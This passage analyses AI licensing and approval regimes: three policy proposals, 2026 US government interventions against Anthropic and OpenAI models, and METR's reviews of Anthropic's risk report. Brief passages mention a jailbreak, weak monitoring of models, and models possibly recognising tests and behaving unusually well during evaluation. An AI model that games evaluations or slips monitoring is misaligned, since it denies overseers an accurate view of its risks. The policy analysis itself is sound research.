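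*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a national regulator for the United States. Commissioners from both parties would run it, and an expert board could order a dangerous model to be shut down even after approval. Developers would need a licence for any training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Data centres above a certain speed would need a second type of licence, and companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third. The regulator would automatically approve a product that was substantially similar to one it had already licensed, as long as the model was not significantly more capable.

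A data centre running exactly at the plan's speed limit, 10^17 operations a second, would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The plan would therefore cover many sites too small to carry out a licensed training run alone, making it harder for developers to avoid the rules by splitting a run between sites.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP and require its approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A council, initially with only those two countries as members, would govern the agreement.

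| | Belfield | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Companies, and countries that import chips | Developers, data centres and makers of AI products | Developers planning mid-sized training runs |
| Main test | Safety of the run and the model; quality of a country's regulation | Plans for managing risk, including shutdown | Size of the run |
| Who decides | National regulators and an international agency | A US regulator | Coalition authorities |
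| Default | No large run without approval, in the final stage | No licence, except for products similar to licensed ones | A ban above the upper limit |
| Effect of a refusal | No run or no release; no chip imports for the country | No training or use; possible shutdown | No run, with inspectors checking the chips |

In all three proposals, a large training run needs someone's active consent, unlike a seabed application that the ISA's Commission has recommended. But the proposals define "large" very differently. The next table uses the threshold of 10^26, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, and GPT-4 is an older OpenAI model.

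| Size of a new training run | Belfield | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | No approval needed | No training licence needed | Approval needed |
| 4 × 10^24 (about the size of DeepSeek-R1) | No approval needed | No training licence needed | Banned |
| 2 × 10^25 (about the size of GPT-4) | No approval needed | Licence needed | Banned |
| 5 × 10^26 | Approval needed | Licence needed | Banned |

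### Fixed limits on training

Scher and colleagues preferred a ban because they thought nobody could judge an application to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They argued that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make such a system share human values. They accepted that a ban would mean giving up some useful technology and that governments currently lack the will to agree to one.

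A fixed limit makes individual refusals almost unnecessary. Developers know that a larger run is illegal, so they have no approval to apply for, just as a manufacturer cannot apply to WHO with a medicine that is missing from its invitations. The coalition's refusal rate would be a poor measure of its strictness, because it would cover only the smaller runs. Developers wanting to train larger models would press governments to raise the limit, which the agreement allows.

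The limit also weakens as training methods improve, since developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is harder to measure than the size of a training run.

The coalition's rules on chips would enforce the ban better than they would enforce the approval requirement. They would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for approval, but about four years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban. Someone with 16 chips could therefore carry out a run that required approval without asking for it, but could hardly carry out a banned one.

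### What a regulator would have to judge

A regulator that approves training has to decide before anyone can test the model. Belfield acknowledged that people often learn what a system can do only after its training or even its release, which is why he used computing power as a rough substitute for risk. An AI regulator at this stage would have a forecast written mostly by the applicant, rather than the trial results a medicines regulator usually has.

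Regulators have better evidence at the release stage, but by then the developer has already paid for training. By the same calculation as for drug trials, if training a model costs $5 billion and releasing it is worth $20 billion, the regulator would have to refuse at least three-quarters of risky models to deter developers from training them.

A developer that is refused permission to release a finished model can still use it internally, perhaps to help build the next one. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop its successor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also proposed compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Without that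 power, the pause would only delay a dangerous model.

The regulator would also need a standard that some models can pass and others fail. Anthropic has said that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around its safeguards. Refusing every model that can be jailbroken would therefore mean refusing all of them. A requirement that new models be about as safe as those already on sale would be much easier to meet, but standards could slip gradually. If ten successive models were each 5 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth would be 63 per cent riskier than the model that preceded the first.

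Like the ISA, AI regulators would make too few decisions to show quickly how strict they were. Belfield expected regulation to focus on 5 to 10 companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. Regulators that refused one application in ten on average would have a 35 per cent chance of refusing none in a year with ten applications.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics object that established AI companies want licensing because it would keep out competitors. The largest companies can afford lawyers and safety tests, and they have the most influence over the rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "cement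 their market position". According to AIAIAI.FYI, the White House adviser David Sacks called Dario Amodei's plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) said the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

US officials made a similar complaint when AI companies asked for an exemption from competition law so they could slow development together. Law360 reported the complaint under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption raises a different problem from licensing, because the companies would be agreeing among themselves without needing a regulator's approval.

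Belfield replied to the objection that frontier training already costs too much for any start-up or university, and that complying with the rules would be a small part of the total cost. Smaller developers would stay below the threshold and face no extra burden.

This reply depends on where the threshold is. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At a rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $11 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million, which some could raise. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, but both are far below the billions that Belfield expected frontier training to cost. He intended the threshold to rise over time, and his reply works only if it does. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more newcomers, and its licence for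 AI products would apply to many companies that never train a large model.

A ban could also protect incumbents. Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep using current AI systems while stopping anyone from training new ones of the same size. Companies that already had such models would keep them, and newcomers could not legally build their own. However, the established companies would lose the chance to build better models, which would be a large sacrifice to make for that protection.

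Critics are right to be suspicious of rules that AI companies write. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals but no clear rules. Vague rules tend to favour companies that can afford to keep talking to officials. But the first two developers that the US government restrained in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, so a power to block models can also hurt the companies that ask for it.

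### The executive order of 2 June

The US government ruled out a licensing system at the start of the summer. President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system in which developers could let the government access their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, would decide which models the system covered, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

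The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later described this as a bar on compulsory licensing, but the wording only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence. The order also does not affect powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

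The table lists the three main interventions that followed. None was a formal refusal as defined for other approval bodies, because the developers had not formally applied.

| Intervention | Type | Legally binding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Export order, later lifted on conditions | Yes | Full withdrawal, then release after 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, late June | Request | No | Limited preview, then public release 13 days later |
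| Cryptography research, autumn | Request | Not so far as is known | Reported pause at three companies |

### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and applied to every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the use of export controls on AI models as unprecedented.

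The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic said the letter lacked specific details and that the real cause seemed to be a jailbreak. The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak would make the models more useful to a foreign intelligence service. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon, a partner and investor in Anthropic, and that the government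 then ran its own tests.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Cybersecurity experts later made much the same point in an open letter. Anthropic still supported letting the government block unsafe models, but wanted a law that made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch, but still received an order afterwards.

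The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, starting with a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June but kept the right to reimpose them. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

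Anthropic made real concessions. The law firm Spencer Fane reported that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, and that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to give the government access to models before release. The executive order had made such access voluntary, but the government used an export order to get Anthropic to commit to it.

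### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI planned to give access to 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer".

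The voluntary system did not have to be ready until 1 August, so officials were applying its main idea before they had settled the rules. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, and it may have expected an order if it declined. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI complied but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The company argued that the process kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

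The limited preview began on 26 June. After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the government had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI could legally have released the model in June without government approval, but it waited until officials were satisfied. Its wait was only five days shorter than the one the binding order imposed on Anthropic. A count of formal decisions would omit GPT-5.6. In the terms used for other bodies, the case is closest to a short deferral followed by approval.

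### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's intervention concerned research, not the release of a model. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

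In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

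The companies' silence does not mean that they had refused the request. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited people familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused work. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) was less sure that every company had complied. The Reuters account is more detailed, so a pause at all three seems likely, but both reports rely on unnamed sources.

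The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. They could be blamed if their findings leaked, and Altman said publicly that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a similar request about a profitable product.

The request may become a rule. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency the first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government last tried to impose such strict controls on cryptography in the 1990s, and failed.

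There may also have been refusals the public does not know about. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say whether any had been permanently blocked, and the Anthropic case could account for two of them. If there were others, the public record makes the US government look more lenient than it is. A secret refusal would also do little to deter other companies from training similar models, because they could not learn from it what they would have to change.

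## Whether an international body could refuse a frontier AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 because their own government wanted them to. An international body would sometimes have to restrain a developer whose government supported it. No such body exists, so there is no record of refusals to study, but most of the causes that make refusals rare at other international approval bodies are already visible in the AI industry.

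### A handful of applicants

Belfield's estimate of the number of frontier training runs implies that an international body would receive 5 to 20 applications a year, most of them from American or Chinese companies. WHO's essential medicines committee can spread its refusals over many applicants, but almost every refusal by an AI body would affect one of the two governments whose support it needed most.

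The American and Chinese governments would probably both compare how often the body refused their own companies and the other country's. Suppose it decides five American applications and four Chinese ones in a year and refuses one of the nine. Even if it treats them all alike, there is a 56 per cent chance that the refused application is American. In that case the refusal rate would be 20 per cent for American companies and zero for Chinese ones, and it would take years of further decisions to show that the body was fair.

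Self-selection would spare the body few of these decisions, because the rewards of approval would be large enough for developers to file applications they expected to fail. A developer with a finished model might spend $50 million on tests and paperwork seeking approval for a release worth $20 billion. On average, it would gain by applying if its chance of approval was above 0.25 per cent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

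A low refusal rate would therefore be poor evidence that developers had screened their own models. It would more likely mean that they had added safeguards during the review, as Anthropic did in June, or that the body approved nearly everything.

### Spending committed before the decision

A seabed contractor does most of its exploration after the ISA has approved its plan, whereas AI developers commit huge sums years in advance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including its $500 billion of computing deals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and predated his call for slower progress. That may be true, but the company would presumably still owe most of the money if a regulator refused its next model.

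A developer that is refused could still recover some of this spending, because the same chips can run older models for customers. Suppose it pays $50 billion a year for computing and uses 40 per cent of it for training. A refusal that stops training for six months would idle $10 billion of computing. If the developer can switch half of that to serving customers, it loses $5 billion, which is still enough to justify heavy spending on lobbying and litigation.

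A body that weighed only future harms and benefits would ignore money already spent. Governments would find that harder, because investors, lenders and builders would all complain at once. This pressure is likely to grow. In 2024 Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

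### Evidence that developers control

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has shown how much an outsider can learn about a developer's risks. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a redacted report on the dangers of its models, and let METR read a fuller private version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

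In this assessment, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An approval body with only the public evidence would have overrated one of the applicant's main safeguards. The examples did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was low, so they would not have justified a refusal by themselves, though they might have justified conditions on approval.

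Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The bigger limitation was that the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so they would not have known if the company had left a worrying result out of the private version too.

METR had much more access for a second project, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

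Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain assessment in the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If a licence had required a figure below two, Anthropic would have appeared to pass based on the public version, even though the private version showed that the result was too close to call.

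METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. It therefore wrote the standard as well as supplying the evidence, and an approval body could not let an applicant do both.

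Better access would not make refusal easy. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A body that refused a model on such evidence would have to defend the decision without publishing its reasons in full.

Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also thought METR was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. METR's blunt criticism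 in October is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, but METR was not deciding whether to approve a model.

An international body would find it harder to get the evidence. Anthropic withheld information from the public to keep it from competitors, and a body with Chinese members would include the government of some of those competitors. Chinese developers would object to American inspectors for the same reason. The members might vote without the confidential data, as the governments on the ISA's Council do.

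### American and Chinese positions after the 2026 summits

At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards for AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

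The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

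An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, and the military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. Neither gives anyone the power to stop a company from training a model. The dialogue could still be useful preparation. IFP, a US think tank, recommended that Washington use it to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them.

The United States also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. This fits a policy Anthropic has defended, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government that takes this view will hesitate to let an international body hold back an American developer unless it is sure the body will hold back Chinese ones too.

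### A model of when refusal pays

A simple inequality brings these pressures together. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Refusal pays if

(1 − e) × B > P + e × L

Here e is the chance that the refused run goes ahead anyway, and B is the harm avoided if the run is stopped. P is the political damage from refusing. L is the oversight the body loses if the developer carries on outside its control. The left side is the expected benefit of refusing, and the right side is the expected loss.

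Refusal is worthwhile only while e is below (B − P) / (B + L), which is 0.5 when B = 10, P = 3 and L = 4. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | B | P | L | Refusal pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Political cost doubles | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Political cost falls to 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| The body has no oversight to lose | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
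| Half the harm would happen anyway | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Very little harm to avoid | 2 | 3 | 4 | Never |

The fifth row matters most for AI, because a rival may soon train a similar model. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. A refusal can therefore stop a training run but prevent only part of the harm.

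The fourth row implies that a body's success as a supervisor can make it reluctant to refuse a developer, because the better its access to developers, the more it loses by driving one away.

The inequality so far assumes the body knows how dangerous the model is. Suppose instead that it sees a 50 per cent chance the model would do 20 units of harm and a 50 per cent chance it is safe. Expected harm is still 10. But if stopping a safe model means losing 4 units of benefit, such as new medicines, the expected gain from stopping the run falls to 8. Refusal is then worthwhile only while e is below 0.42.

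### Six design choices

Designers could change any of these terms, though usually at a cost.

| Design choice | Main effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on computing or capability | Lowers P, because nobody singles out a developer | Blocks safe models and misses dangerous ones below the limit |
| Approval that lapses unless renewed | Lowers P, because no majority has to vote to stop a model | Disputes between governments can shut down safe models |
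| Licence before the main spending | Lowers P, because less money is at stake | The body knows less about the model |
| Pooled funding | Lowers the part of P that comes from lost fees | Large contributors can still apply pressure |
| Independent testing | Gives a better estimate of B | Wrong results and leaked secrets |
| Control of chip supply | Lowers e | Intrusive inspections, and a reason to build rival chips |

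A fixed limit on computing power is the easiest to defend, since an inspector can count operations more objectively than anyone can judge a safety argument. But it would quickly become outdated if training methods kept improving. If they became three times as efficient every year, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would need only 10^24 after about two years. The body would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capabilities, and either government on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose could probably block a reduction.

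A limit on capability would not become outdated in this way, but the body could apply it only after training, and the result would depend on tests that the developer might influence. Belfield also accepted that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training across many sites weakened the link between computing power and capability.

If a licence lapses unless governments renew it, a government can stop a model by withholding consent. Under the ISA's 60-day rule, by contrast, delay leads to approval. But governments may withhold consent for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose renewal needs both American and Chinese agreement, and each government blocks a safe model 10 per cent of the time over some other dispute, such as tariffs. The model has an 81 per cent chance of being renewed once but only a 53 per cent chance of being renewed three times in a row. Letting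 a licence lapse also does little to stop a model that its developer has already published for anyone to copy.

Requiring a licence before the main spending would reduce the pressure from investors. If a developer had to seek approval for a $5 billion run after a $50 million pilot, a refusal would waste only the money spent on the pilot, or 1 per cent of the cost of the full run. However, Anthropic warned in its risk report that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so a harmless pilot would provide only limited evidence that the full model was safe. The body would refuse some safe runs and approve some dangerous ones. It would also have to act before developers signed contracts for data centres, because they can commit most of the money before they plan any particular run.

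Pooled funding would help less. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $500 billion of computing deals, spread over five years, would raise $100 million a year, more than six times the ISA's annual budget. The body could then refuse an applicant without losing income. But the loss of fees is probably a small part of what makes refusal politically difficult, and the American and Chinese governments could still apply pressure in other ways.

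Belfield also suggested pooling AI development in a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. This would bring frontier training to a few secure sites, where it would be easier to monitor. It would also make governments the applicants, and the Council's caution over Nauru Ocean Resources suggests that an international body finds it hard to refuse a government-backed applicant.

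Independent testing would give the body grounds for refusal that did not come from the applicant. But if dangerous models are rare, many refusals could be mistaken even with a good test. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous, and that the test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The body would refuse 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so more than half its refusals would be wrong. Suppose it then retested the 17 flagged models and refused only those flagged again. If the second result was independent of the first, it would refuse about 6 dangerous models and 1 safe one, but it would approve about 4 dangerous models instead of 2.

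Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. If so, even an independent evaluator might see unusually good behaviour. Testers also need access to valuable secrets, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors might pass them on.

### Chips as a means of enforcement

Controlling chips would do the most to reduce e, the chance that a refused run goes ahead anyway. In the example, refusing has an expected benefit of 2 and an expected cost of 6.2 when e is 0.8. If chip controls cut e to 0.3, the benefit rises to 7 and the cost falls to 4.2, so the body would have good reason to refuse the same model.

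Monitoring would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law enforcement agencies locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to monitored sites. Only groups of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, could go unmonitored, so even some small companies and universities would be inspected. Belfield described a less intrusive check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported run, but the auditor learns nothing else about what it is computing.

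Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledged that inspections could leak sensitive information. They accepted these drawbacks because they thought a race to superintelligence was more dangerous.

American export policy creates a further problem for Belfield's proposal, which uses access to chips as a reward for good regulation. If the United States withholds the best chips from China whatever China does, China can't lose access to them by ignoring the body. Export limits also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply, which would make it easier for Chinese developers to ignore a later refusal. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to promise to sell some to China if it complied.

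### The case that it could refuse

The people who would have to accept a refusal increasingly say they want limits. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably, according to Karpf. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

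Some of this support would disappear once a company faced a refusal. But many developers and governments could sincerely prefer a limit on everyone over a race that none of them can leave on their own. Suppose a government loses 3 units when its own developer has to stop and gains 4 when its rival's developer stops. It would oppose a refusal that affected only its own developer, but would gain 1 unit from a limit that stopped both.

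This can work without much trust between the two governments if they can check each other's chips, which are easier to find than the data a seabed contractor keeps private. Anthropic complied with the June export order despite disagreeing with it, which is recent evidence that developers obey a determined government.

High stakes do not always prevent a refusal either, as the IAEA's decision on the Arak reactor showed. An AI body could begin with similar partial decisions, such as allowing a model to help with medical research but not with training its successor.

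### The case that it could not

The examples of successful restraint depend on a national government that can fine a company or prosecute its managers. An international body would need the developer's own government to enforce its decisions. Nauru Ocean Resources' parent company had to look for a second regulator before it could threaten to leave the International Seabed Authority (ISA). An American or Chinese developer already has a second regulator at home, and its country could leave the body and take most of the applications with it.

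Developers' support for restraint is also less firm than their essays suggest. Calvin's list included a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. It also included a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, which he thought seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the US government to block a model. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model "when something looks wrong". But a company that wants it to be hard for its own government to block a model would probably want it to be at least as hard for an international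 body with Chinese members.

The body would also have trouble proving that something is wrong. METR read Anthropic's private report, criticised it severely and still thought the risk was probably low. A cautious regulator might have refused because the company had not proved its case. But if regulators applied that standard consistently, they might have to refuse every frontier model, and few governments would support this until a serious accident changed their minds.

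The case against refusing is stronger for a body that judges each model separately. If the home government backs the developer, the chance that the run goes ahead despite a refusal may be as high as 0.9. In the example, refusing then brings a benefit of 1 and a loss of 6.6. If the home government agrees with the refusal, the run is much less likely to go ahead, but that government could usually have stopped it under its own laws.

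An international body would be most useful when two governments were each willing to restrain their developers only if the other did the same. A limit agreed in advance and enforced through chips suits that situation better than a vote on each model, because neither government would have to accept a decision aimed at one of its companies. Such a body might never refuse anyone, but that would suggest deterrence only if inspectors could show that nobody was secretly training models above the limit.
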